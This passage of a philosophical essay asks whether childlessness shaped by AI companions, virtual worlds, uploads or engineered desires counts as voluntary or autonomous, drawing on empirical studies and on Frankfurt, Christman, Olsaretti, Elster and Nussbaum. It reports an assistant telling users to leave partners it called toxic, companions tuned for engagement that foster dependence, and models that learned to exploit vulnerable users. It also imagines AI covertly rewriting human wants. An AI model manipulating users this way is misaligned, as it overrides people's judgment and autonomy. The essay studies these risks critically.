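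Researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about emotional and personal topics and others about politics.

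In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. The main measure, how sad people felt when conversations ended, was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions also ended the study about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, after adjusting for their interest at the start.

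On average, wanting and liking diverged, but for most individuals they moved in the same direction. About 45% of people came to like and want the AI more, and 18% came to like and want it less. Another 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern that suggests dependence. Using a warm version instead of a cold one produced about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users. When the conversations were also emotional instead of political, the increase was one for every 11.

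Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of wanting. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI, so the study's ending may partly explain it. The result for future companionship is better evidence, although it relies on what people said they would do.

These findings don't fit the companion case perfectly, because that case requires people to be satisfied with their lives. Someone who craves a companion and enjoys it less each week sounds more dependent than contented. The warm versions also had no detectable effect on users' emotional health, loneliness or social connections. However, the most appealing version was only moderately warm, and the most intense one put people off. Companies could probably make a companion that stays enjoyable for longer.

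Whether they do will depend partly on what they measure. An app that learns from people's enjoyment is under some pressure not to tire them, but if it learns from return visits, making people dependent can improve its results. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that engagement targets are one cause of harm, and note that the developers of the chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimized it for engagement. They also warn against serving immediate wants at the expense of what people want to want, which they compare to handing a cigarette to someone trying to quit. These are hypotheses, but the trial makes them more plausible.

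Many users seem to invite this sort of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

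Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A moderate or severe risk of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development. In some of the worst conversations, users repeatedly asked whether their partner loved them or was manipulating them. Claude called the partners toxic or narcissistic and told the users to leave, and some decided to end relationships on that basis.

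In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were above average even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were lower when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often because the users regretted it. Training a system directly on such ratings would therefore teach it to avoid influence that people regret, but would do little to discourage influence that they never notice.

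However, companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone. They often use a preference model, a program that predicts which answers human raters would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over a user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the full set. That is better than the ratings would suggest, but it also means this part of the training did little to discourage the behavior.

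This evidence falls far short of showing that AI makes people stop wanting children. Kirk and colleagues report nothing about family plans. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't observe how anyone's wants changed over months. The clearest effect on wants is a 6-point increase in people's interest in AI companionship after one month of short conversations. To produce the companion case, this effect would have to spread from what people want from AI to what they want from life, and last for decades in nearly everyone.

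The trial gives some evidence against the first of those steps, since people's social connections didn't measurably suffer. It also gives a little evidence for that step, because the warm versions moved people's view of the AI by 14 points on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in the study. Someone who regards an AI as a friend may find it easier to accept one as a partner. In future trials, researchers could easily ask how many children people want, although a month is probably too short to change a preference held for years.

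### Proposals for governing preference change

Kanwal and Tran think it's impossible to stop AI from influencing what people want, so they propose five limits on how it does so.

Two of the limits concern the mind as a whole. An AI shouldn't increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values, and the person shouldn't regret the result when judging it by the wants they end up with. Neither limit would prevent the engineered case. A man torn between his companion and his wish for children would feel less conflict if the wish disappeared, and he wouldn't regret losing it. Kanwal and Tran call this absence of regret "reflective endorsement", but their version doesn't require the person to know how the new want arose.

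Another limit applies to the size of the change. Let Δ*ₜ* be the distance at time *t* between the wants a person is likely to have with the AI and those they would have under some baseline, such as no AI at all or a human tutor. The rule sets a maximum δ for the distance at any time and a maximum *B* for the total:

Δ*ₜ* ≤ δ for every *t*, and ΣΔ*ₜ* ≤ *B*

This would rule out the engineered case if the limits were strict enough. It is less useful against gradual change, because each generation may start from the wants it grew up with. Suppose the rule let AI reduce the number of children people want by at most a tenth per generation. Starting from 2.1, the number would fall below one after eight generations, even though the change in each generation stayed within the limit.

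The remaining limits help more here. An AI shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, so it couldn't exaggerate the misery of parenthood. When it is unsure what a person really wants, it should keep their options open, including their ability to change their mind. A companion that followed this rule would be careful about encouraging a user in her thirties to put off having children, because she might want them later and be unable to have any.

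Kanwal and Tran present these limits as a starting point and do not specify the thresholds or the baseline. They admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without AI works badly when their existing wants come from addiction or discrimination. Someone has to decide which changes are improvements, and that decision is open to the charge of paternalism.

The charge is harder to avoid for proposals that give AI a positive goal. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) observes that an AI can be very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and would therefore judge AI systems by whether they give people a lasting ability to flourish. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support flourishing, and they cite research that counts close relationships as part of it. An AI with that goal might encourage a contented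 user of a companion app to find a human partner. A user who hadn't asked for this could reasonably reply that it was none of the AI's business.

Laukkonen and colleagues respond to this objection by distinguishing guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that somebody else imposes. A user might tell the AI that she wants a family and ask it to remind her when she spends too many evenings online. Her agreement answers the objection in her case, but this approach doesn't help people who never set a goal, and many of the Reddit users in AI relationships entered them by accident. The same principle would also require the AI to help people who sincerely asked for support in staying childless.

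Koralus is more suspicious of steering in general. Defenders of nudges argue that every choice has some setting, so it is better to design the setting well. Koralus replies that surroundings can influence people without anyone deliberately steering them, as in the many old cities that grew without a planner. He fears that well-meant nudging by AI could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism", and would rather have AI ask people questions that help them reach their own conclusions.

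Lang (2025) reaches a similar view in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, which asks whether an AI adviser should keep to a user's original values or follow them as they change. He thinks it should do neither automatically. The adviser should point out mismatches between what users say they value and what they do, and work through these with the user. Such a companion might remind its user that she once hoped for two children, and ask whether she has changed her mind or only put it off. That question seems useful if asked once a year, but asking it every week starts to look like pressure to have children.

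Paternalism is a much stronger objection to rules about what people should want than to rules about how companies may influence them. A ban on training AI companions to maximize the time people spend with them leaves users free to want whatever they like. Requiring companions to promote parenthood would also engineer people's preferences, but in favor of children. Rules about influence can't guarantee that people will keep wanting children, though, because they would still allow honest arguments and attractive new options. In the virtual-life case, the new options might be enough to end births.

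## When a choice that AI has shaped is still voluntary

Suppose a woman who once hoped for two children decides, after ten years with an AI companion, that she doesn't want any. Nobody would stop her from having them, and she is happy with her decision. Philosophers disagree about what would make her decision voluntary. Some think it depends on what options she had. Others think it depends on whether she approves of her own wants, how she came to have them, or what other people did to produce them.

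Only the test about her options is strictly a test of voluntariness. The others test autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulation or some other distorting force. The difference matters because a person can make a voluntary choice based on wants that somebody else installed.

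### Having an acceptable alternative

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti calls a choice non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because they believe all the alternatives are unacceptable. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) repeats two of her examples, which show how voluntariness differs from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the journey. Wendy isn't free to leave her city, which has an impassable fence, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there.

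Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that Olsaretti's standard for an acceptable option is objective. An option that would leave someone without food, water or shelter fails it, whatever that person thinks. But people can be wrong about which options they have. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because she wrongly believes a robber's gun is loaded. She could have safely refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily.

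Childlessness in the engineered case is voluntary by this test. Partners, houses and schools are available, and people stay childless because they don't want children, not because they think parenthood would be unbearable. Their choice would be voluntary even if the AI stood ready to prevent every pregnancy, since they would then be in Wendy's position. Olsaretti's definition is a good test of whether circumstances forced a choice, but it doesn't assess where people's wants came from.

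The companion case is less clear. In *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent*, Henden notes that a person who picks an option because they like it so much chooses voluntarily, whether or not they had an acceptable alternative. Most contented users would meet that standard. But Henden, who is writing about whether heroin addicts can consent to research that offers them free heroin, also argues that people with plenty of self-control can still choose non-voluntarily if their circumstances convince them that nothing else is bearable. A lonely man might choose an AI partner because he believes no human would ever want him and can't face life alone. If the companion encouraged that belief, it made his choice non-voluntary without changing what he wanted.

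Choosing an AI partner is also different from choosing to be childless, and many people in the companion case never make the second choice. They choose another evening with the companion, several thousand times, until they are too old to have children. Colburn analyzes a recovering alcoholic's decision to quit as a choice about the next drink plus an intention about later ones. The companion user has no such intention about later evenings. Each evening's choice may be voluntary, but it would be misleading to say that these people voluntarily gave up having children.

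In the upload case, someone might upload to avoid death. If death counts as an unacceptable alternative, their uploading is non-voluntary. Their childlessness could still be voluntary, because they could have children before uploading.

Olsaretti's account can give a strange result even when AI has not shaped people's preferences. Suppose people stop having children because they find parenthood morally unacceptable, convinced, as Benatar is, that bringing someone into existence is always wrong. Colburn would treat an option as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser or people whose well-being the chooser shares. Otherwise, a man who saves a drowning baby because he sees no morally acceptable alternative would act non-voluntarily. In her reply, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts Colburn's point about mistaken beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options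 should matter too. If it does, and Benatar is right, then people who end humanity for his reasons may do so non-voluntarily. If he is wrong, they have misjudged what is acceptable and their choice is voluntary. Colburn's restriction avoids this result, which is a reason to prefer it.

### Approving of one's own wants

Harry Frankfurt's account of free will concerns desires about desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a particular first-order desire. A second-order volition is the stronger desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. On Frankfurt's view, people's wills are free when they act on the desires they want to act on.

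Frankfurt's examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving but gives in to it. The willing addict is glad to have it and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university's notes, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. The "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires should win. A contented user of an AI companion resembles the willing addict if she is glad of her attachment, and the wanton if she has never thought about it. People who drift into these relationships may well resemble the wanton, at least in regard to their childlessness.

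When an AI has engineered a preference, the result of Frankfurt's test depends on how much of the person's mind the AI changed. Suppose a woman regarded her wish for children as one of the best things about her. If the AI removes only that wish, she will still want to want children, and her childlessness will fail the test. If the AI also removes this second-order desire, her childlessness will pass. A test of autonomy is flawed if a person does better on it the more an AI has tampered with her mind.

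*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) gives a version of an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hardworking graduate student. Beth works less hard but is thriving in her own way. The dean can't tolerate this, so he hypnotizes Beth until her psychology matches Ann's. Both women are now devoted to scholarship and approve of their devotion. Yet most people would regard Ann as autonomous and Beth as the victim of an attack on her autonomy. Since their present attitudes are the same, the difference has to come from their pasts.

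A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Beth's values are hers now, and that the dean wronged the woman she used to be. This reply has some force, since Beth might reasonably refuse to let anyone change her back after twenty happy years as a scholar. But a defender who says this concedes that Beth's approval of her new values doesn't settle whether the dean had the right to give them to her.

### Accepting how a want arose

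In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that whether a want is autonomous depends partly on its history. Roughly, a want is autonomous if the person wouldn't reject how it developed after learning about it. The person's reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that would disable it. Passing this test is close to reflective endorsement, in which a person approves of a want after learning how it arose and thinking it over.

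If people in the companion case learned that a company had designed their partners to hold their attention, some would probably feel used. Others would probably mind no more than diners mind that a restaurant wants them to come back. In the virtual-life case, most people would presumably accept how their preference formed, because they tried a simulated world and liked it better.

The verdict on the engineered case depends on whether it is judged before or after the change. Beth would have rejected the dean's plan before the hypnosis, but afterwards she might thank him. Similarly, most people who wanted children would presumably object to an AI that planned to remove the wish, but nobody minds once it has done so. Christman's conditions on reflection ought to keep Beth's gratitude from counting. But to apply them, someone has to work out whether the hypnosis changed only what she wants or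 also how she thinks about her wants.

### Freedom from manipulation

On a different approach, a want is autonomous only if nobody produced it by manipulation. This approach follows Mele in calling an influence manipulative if it bypasses a person's capacities for controlling their own mental life. Hypnosis bypasses those capacities, but an argument does not, because the person can use them to evaluate it.

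The choice in the engineered case is plainly not voluntary. In the companion case, an AI can be good company without manipulating anyone, but it manipulates users if it finds out which ones are vulnerable and exploits them. Williams and Carroll's models learned to do this without instructions. The choice in the virtual-life case is voluntary if companies describe their worlds honestly. A company would be manipulating people if it let them believe their simulated children had feelings when the children had none.

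Uploading poses a special difficulty because nobody can try it before choosing it. People would have to rely on what existing uploads told them. A company able to adjust digital minds could make sure those uploads were content, so their reports might be sincere but worthless as evidence.

Applied to the choice not to have children, the four accounts give these verdicts:

| Case | Acceptable alternatives | Approval of one's wants | Acceptance of their history | Freedom from manipulation |
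|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Passes, unless people believe no human would have them | Passes if people have thought about it | Varies from person to person | Depends on how the companion holds attention |
| Virtual-life | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes if companies are honest |
| Upload | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Doubtful if companies can adjust the uploads |
| Engineered | Passes | Passes if the AI was thorough | Fails by the old wants, passes by the new | Fails |
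| Unshaped | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### When AI shapes the reflection too

Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts both rely on reflection, and an AI that can shape wants can also shape reflection. Suppose a man wonders whether his preference not to have children is his own, and after thinking it over decides that it is. But he has discussed such questions with an AI since he was six, and it taught him what counts as a good reason. He could examine how he reflects, but only by using other habits of thought, which the AI may also have shaped.

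Frankfurt faced a version of this regress before anyone applied it to AI. If first-order desires need the approval of second-order ones, it isn't clear why second-order desires don't need the approval of third-order ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he first answered that a person can end the series with a "decisive" commitment, and later that it ends when the person is satisfied, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance. This may accurately describe how people stop doubting themselves, but it doesn't help when an AI has produced the satisfaction along with the person's desires.

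If an AI shapes what people approve of, their approval can stop being evidence that their wants are their own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the wants in some group are people's own, by whatever standard is correct. After careful reflection, people approve of 90% of the wants that are their own and 30% of those that aren't. A want that someone approves of then has a 75% chance of being their own, since 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Now suppose an AI trains people to approve of 99% of their wants of both kinds. The chance falls back to 50%, the same as before anyone reflected, even though people now approve of almost all their wants.

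They need a check that the AI hasn't influenced. In the companion case there may be several. A user could spend six months without the companion, talk to friends who have children, or read what she wrote about her hopes at twenty. If her preference survives, she has some reason to trust it. None of this would work in the engineered case, because the change would still be there after six months. Checking would also get harder with each generation, as fewer people remained who had formed their views without AI.

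### If every want has an outside cause

Anyone who distrusts AI-shaped wants has to explain why other wants deserve more trust. The case against distrusting them goes like this:

1. Every want has causes outside the person who has it.
2. The wish for children is no exception. It comes from evolution and social pressure, and nobody consented to either.
3. People's wish for children is nevertheless their own.
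4. So a want can be a person's own even if it came from outside and without consent.
5. The influence of AI doesn't differ in any important way from that of evolution and social pressure.

It follows that AI-shaped wants are no less people's own than the wish for children is.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. If the third is false, people's wish for children was never their own, so an AI that removed it would take away nothing of theirs. Bales accepts the fourth because all human desires have external causes, yet people are ordinarily autonomous. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth.

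Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, supports this view with an example in which natural selection eventually produces people born with a much stronger love of art or science than ours. It would be odd to call them less free than we are. A machine then builds a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of one of them. Petersen thinks that if the evolved person is free, so is the duplicate.

But the fifth premise can't be true of every outside influence, or it would also excuse the dean who hypnotized Beth. An important difference is that Beth had other values before the dean interfered, whereas Petersen's duplicate never had any others. For people who already have wants of their own, AI might differ from evolution in several ways.

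One difference is that evolution doesn't intend anything, but this matters less than it seems to. Parents deliberately shape what their children want, usually without making them less autonomous, and Bales doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. Unintended influence can also be objectionable, as Williams and Carroll's models show.

Secrecy is another possible difference. If a companion told its user every evening that its makers had designed it to keep her from going out, she could take that into account. But disclosure has to come before the change, because telling Beth about the hypnosis afterwards wouldn't undo it. Even with advance notice, an AI that removed everyone's wish for children would still be doing something terrible if people couldn't refuse.

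Whether people can revise a desire is a more promising test of whether it is voluntary. As Bales presents Mele's view, an outside influence compels people if it gives them a desire and leaves them practically unable to shed it. Evolution and social pressure don't usually compel people to want children in this sense, since many people lose that desire or never have it. Someone who engineers a contented extinction can't allow many exceptions, so they have a strong reason to make the preference for childlessness hard to shed.

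But people can't easily shed their desires for food and warmth either. Bales answers that these are only a few desires in a rich mental life, and that people can revise most of their desires. An AI that engineered people's preferences might likewise leave them autonomous in nearly every respect and still deprive them of control over whether they want children.

It may also matter whose interests the influence serves. Bales argues that a person's autonomy suffers if they have a desire because it makes them useful to whoever created them. A related complaint applies to companies that profit from their users' attention, but it also applies to governments that want more taxpayers and parents who want grandchildren, so it isn't specific to AI. Good intentions wouldn't be enough to excuse the influence either. In one of Bales's examples, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is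 in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He can wrong her even if she is no worse off. An AI that removed people's wish for children because it expected this to make them happier would be acting like the husband, on a much larger scale.

So the fifth premise is false in the engineered case, mainly because the AI bypasses people's judgment and gives them little chance of reversing the result. The premise is much more plausible in the virtual-life case, where people respond to something they enjoy and can leave. The companion case falls between these two, and whether the premise holds may vary by product.

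### Beings designed to want what others chose

Petersen's duplicate comes from a debate about whether it would be wrong to create artificial persons who want to serve us. He thinks it might not be. The central example in *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) is a robot as intelligent as a human that loves clean laundry as intensely as people love sex. It does the laundry because it wants to, and if it changed its mind, forcing it to continue would be slavery.

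Petersen insists that the desire must be there from the start. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give servile desires to an existing person against their will. A robot built to love laundry has no earlier will to override. It is also hard to say whom its makers have wronged, because a robot built to love sculpture instead would have been a different robot, and the laundry robot would never have existed. This is a form of the nonidentity problem, which arises when the act that seems to wrong someone is also the reason they exist. Petersen isn't certain of his conclusion and admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy".

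Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object to creating such servants, partly because they would lack self-respect. Their example is Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He has the same moral status as his owner but doesn't see himself as an equal, and they blame his designers for that.

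Schwitzgebel and Garza's other objection concerns freedom, and it applies even to a being that isn't servile. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose designers gave it an overwhelming desire to dive into the Sun for science. It begins its dive with its first thought. Second Probe has robot parents, goes to school, meets others with different values, and gradually decides to become a solar scientist. By the end its mind is almost identical to Sun Probe's, and it makes the same dive just as joyfully. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it had time to consider other ways to live. They propose that any AI with a humanlike ability to reflect should get a real opportunity to explore its values and change them.

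Bales also considers servility a problem, but he thinks the problem is that a servant's desires depend on someone else's. The robot wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean floor. He adds that its makers treat it as a tool by choosing its desires to suit themselves. Against the nonidentity argument, he cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The couple acts wrongly even if the child's life is better than no life.

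The philosopher Bartek Chomanski criticizes the designers' character instead. He thinks they show the vice of manipulativeness, because they are too willing to arrange another person's choices. This would be a fault even if the servants were autonomous and had good lives. But in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, he argues that the wrongness of building such servants doesn't justify making it a crime.

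### People raised by AI from birth

In a slow decline, some people might have AI nannies and tutors from the first week of life and never want children. Unlike Beth, they had no earlier preference for the AI to override. This seems to put them in the same position as Petersen's laundry robot, and one might conclude that nobody has wronged them.

The comparison fails because raising a child isn't the same as creating one. The laundry robot would not have existed without its love of laundry, but a baby exists before it has any view about parenthood, and the same baby could have grown up wanting a family. The nonidentity argument therefore doesn't justify an AI raising children to be childless. Petersen himself thinks it wrong to engineer a particular person into a less fulfilling life than they would otherwise have had, though for many people a childless life clearly isn't less fulfilling.

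The objections to servility mostly don't apply here. A woman who doesn't want children isn't abasing herself, and her desires don't depend on what the AI wants. Chomanski's objection would apply if someone had deliberately planned her upbringing so that she would never want children. If the AI had only been a charming nanny, it would be hard to accuse anyone of manipulativeness.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's comparison between the two probes is the most useful here. A twenty-year upbringing doesn't guarantee a real chance to explore. A girl who knows several families, hears her tutor argue both sides and spends some of her time away from AI resembles Second Probe. If every story, friend and teacher instead leads her toward the same conclusion, she is closer to Sun Probe, even though she reached that conclusion gradually.

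Human parents often try to control what their children value, and some communities work hard to hide other ways of life from them. By the same standard, this also limits the children's autonomy. But parents are bad at controlling values, and they disagree with each other, so most children meet someone who lives differently. If one company's AI raised nearly every child, this accidental protection would disappear. Late in the population decline, even a scrupulous AI would struggle to replace it, because there would be hardly any parents left for a child to meet.

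### Engineering a stronger wish for children

A government worried about extinction might want to use the same methods to raise the birth rate. Suppose it put a drug in the water that gave everyone an intense and permanent longing for children. People would be as satisfied with this desire as people in the engineered case are with theirs, and many happy families would result.

Most of the arguments against engineered childlessness apply equally to this drug. It bypasses people's judgment, and those who had decided against children would have rejected it beforehand. Bales observes that on Mele's account, desires that people cannot shed can impair their autonomy even if the desires are not servile. If the government wanted workers and soldiers, it would also be treating its citizens as tools. Someone who condemns engineered childlessness but would welcome the drug is probably objecting to the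 end of humanity rather than to the engineering.

Milder versions are easier to accept. Bales suspects that a designer can preserve a being's autonomy by choosing its goals for the sake of its own flourishing and leaving it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. A slightly stronger or weaker fondness for babies, which people could easily outweigh or ignore, might meet that description.

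Whether the person asked for the change also matters a lot. A man who wishes he shared his wife's longing for a child might request a drug to give him that longing. A woman who can't have children might ask an AI to remove a longing that causes her only pain. If both understand what they are asking for, and an AI hasn't steered them into it, neither request seems objectionable, even though one creates a wish for children and the other removes it. If everyone on Earth asked to lose the wish, humanity would end, so whether that would be acceptable is a separate question.

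The two directions differ in what they put at risk. A government could admit that its drug violated people's autonomy and still argue that preventing extinction was worth it. That argument can succeed only if a contented extinction would be very bad, and facts about whose wants are autonomous can't establish that.

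## Whether the wish for no children is an adaptive preference

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox can't reach a bunch of grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls a want that changes in this way an adaptive preference. He uses the fox to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By their standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

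The last people in a contented extinction don't want children. If they are like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, this is weak evidence that they have lost nothing. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the fox's preference, and the wish for no children looks defective on some of their accounts but not on others.

### What is wrong with the fox's preference

Elster objects that the fox adjusts his wants without realizing it. He calls doing this knowingly "character planning" and has no objection to it. Suppose two men learn they are infertile. One grieves and then deliberately builds a life he can enjoy without children. The other finds, to his relief, that he never liked children much. Only the second man has an adaptive preference.

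Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, explains that Elster's definition excludes several other ways in which wants change, including learning and deliberate manipulation by someone else. Learning tends to change people permanently, whereas adaptive preferences change back when circumstances do, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving. Under Elster's test, necessity can't have shaped people's desire to do something if they are free both to do it and not to do it.

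Nussbaum thinks Elster's account covers too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people are probably better off giving up ambitions like that. A serf who gives up on political equality makes the same kind of adjustment, but his case seems much worse. She argues that the difference lies in what people have a right to, which Elster's account leaves out. His account also covers too little, because it only includes people who once wanted what they gave up, as the fox wanted the grapes. Many people in bad conditions have never wanted anything better.

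In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a survey near Calcutta found that 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows. Yet widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who explains that even a hungry, homeless person can be happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

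Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished but didn't think of themselves that way. After a government program encouraged them to expect more, they began to demand clean water and wouldn't have chosen to go back to their old lives. For Sen and Nussbaum, the trouble with an adaptive preference is that a person's satisfaction hides a deprivation. They measure deprivation by capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something important. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes choice in matters of reproduction, but nobody has to use a capability, so a woman who could have a family and doesn't want one isn't deprived.

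The philosopher Serene Khader looks instead at whether a preference is bad for the person who has it. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book of the same name, reports that she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it was formed in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and if the person might change it after reflection and under better conditions. It doesn't have to be unconscious or irrational. Khader also warns against mistaking a reasonable choice among bad options for a preference. For example, a woman might reasonably risk catching HIV from her husband, without preferring that risk, because refusing him could mean losing his income and her physical safety.

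Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks the fox's lack of awareness can't be the whole problem, because people don't consciously decide to be hungry or sleepy either. He objects to the influence on the fox because it is covert, meaning that it explains the fox's preference only as long as the fox doesn't know about it. If the fox realized that he called the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he could no longer give their sourness as his reason for not wanting them. Colburn compares this to a cinema that flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film. By the interval people want ice cream, and they would probably say it is because ice cream is delicious. They actually want it because of the pictures, so Colburn thinks they haven't decided for themselves what is worth wanting.

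### The five cases

For people who are already adults when the decline begins, the four accounts give these answers to whether the preference is adaptive:

| Case | Unconscious adjustment to lost options | Satisfaction that hides deprivation | Conflict with basic flourishing | Covert influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Only for people who had given up on finding a partner | Only for people who had no real chance of a family | Only if people need human partners or children to flourish | Yes, if the companion's methods work only in secret |
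| Virtual-life | No | No | Only if people can't flourish in a simulated world | No, if companies are honest |
| Upload | Not before uploading, but possibly afterwards | Depends on what an upload can do | Depends on whether an upload can flourish | Yes, if companies secretly adjust the uploads who recommend it |
| Engineered | No | No | Only if people need children to flourish | Yes if the AI acts in secret, probably not if it acts openly |
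| Unshaped | No | No | Only if people need children to flourish | No |

The wish for no children is surprisingly hard to classify as an adaptive preference when an AI has engineered it. The AI leaves partners, houses and schools in place, so nobody is adjusting to a lost option, and Elster treats manipulation as a separate problem. Sen can't point to a missing opportunity. Nussbaum could object that the AI has damaged people's ability to think critically about how to live, which she also values, but that is different from objecting that their contentment hides a deprivation.

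Khader's definition has a further difficulty. Even if childlessness conflicts with basic flourishing, and an AI able to rewrite desires counts as a bad condition in which to form them, the wish for no children is adaptive only if people might be persuaded to give it up. An AI that changed desires thoroughly enough would leave nobody persuadable, so the definition wouldn't count the wish as adaptive. Frankfurt's test has a similar flaw. The LibreTexts chapter quotes another wording from Khader's book that avoids this problem. Its third condition is that the person wouldn't have formed the preference in good conditions, which is true however thorough the AI was.

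On Colburn's account, it matters whether the AI is open about what it has done. Suppose it announces that it has altered everybody's brain. People still don't want children, but they now correctly attribute this to the alteration, so the influence is no longer covert. Colburn could still object, because he doesn't claim that only covert influence threatens independent judgment. But the obvious objection to the engineered case is that the AI bypassed people's judgment, which is a complaint about manipulation rather than adaptation.

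Covert influence is a more useful idea in the companion case. Colburn borrows an example about an imaginary cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertisements link it to an unconscious desire for adventure. The link works only while it is unstated, because an advertisement that said "Do you have a sense of adventure? Then use this brand of cosmetics" would be ridiculous. A companion might tell its user every night that it missed her. The influence is covert if she comes back because she feels missed and would stop if she learned that the company had tested forty phrases and kept the one that brought the most people back, but not if she would come back anyway because she enjoys the conversation.

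### Why most early users aren't like the fox

An AI companion adds an attractive option and doesn't directly remove any. If a fox finds a peach tree and stops caring about the grapes, he simply prefers peaches and isn't deceiving himself about the grapes. Many early users of AI companions would be in this position. They could still look for a human partner and have children, so they pass Elster's test of being free to do otherwise.

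Some of them would still resemble the fox, because they had bad options before they ever used a companion. A man who can't afford a home, or who has spent ten years failing to find a partner, may decide that family life was never for him. The companion makes giving up more comfortable, though it didn't create his problem. Believing that he has no chance is enough to make him adjust his preferences, even if the belief is false. The LibreTexts chapter points out that this could also mislead capability theorists. Someone may wrongly think a real opportunity is closed to them and look from the outside like a person who freely turned it down.

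Age also removes options. A woman who spends her thirties with an AI companion, always meaning to think about children later, may be unable to have them by 46. If she then concludes that parenthood would have been tedious, her case closely resembles the fox's. Ruan warns that an AI agent can pursue a person's stated goal while narrowing that person's ability to revise it. A companion would do this if it helped her with everything she asked for but never mentioned that her fertility was declining. Better fertility medicine would keep the option open longer and also provide a test. If she became interested in children again as soon as she learned she could have them, her earlier indifference was probably sour grapes.

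Other people's choices can narrow her options too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she meets 50 single people a year and 4% of them would make a good match. If they all want a human partner, she meets two good prospects a year, or 30 between the ages of 25 and 40. If nine out of ten prefer AI partners, she meets three in those fifteen years. A good dating service could help the remaining people find each other, especially in big cities, but anyone who takes an AI companion for pleasure still leaves slightly worse options for people who don't want one.

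### How later generations could lose the option

In a slow population decline, people born later have fewer chances to start a family. No demographic data can show how this would change over many generations of AI companions, but some of it follows from arithmetic. Suppose everyone lives to 80, women have their children at 30, and the birth rate has stayed the same long enough for the mix of ages to settle. If the population stays the same size, about 19% of people are under 15. The share is 8% at one child per woman and about 0.5% at 0.2 children per woman.

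Institutions for children would shrink as the number of children fell. At one child per woman, a town school with 400 pupils has 50 after three generations, and the town may well close it and send the children elsewhere. Families would shrink too. If every woman has one child, those children have no brothers or sisters, and their children have no aunts, uncles or cousins. A young couple who wanted a baby would have few relatives to help and few friends with children, and might never have held a baby.

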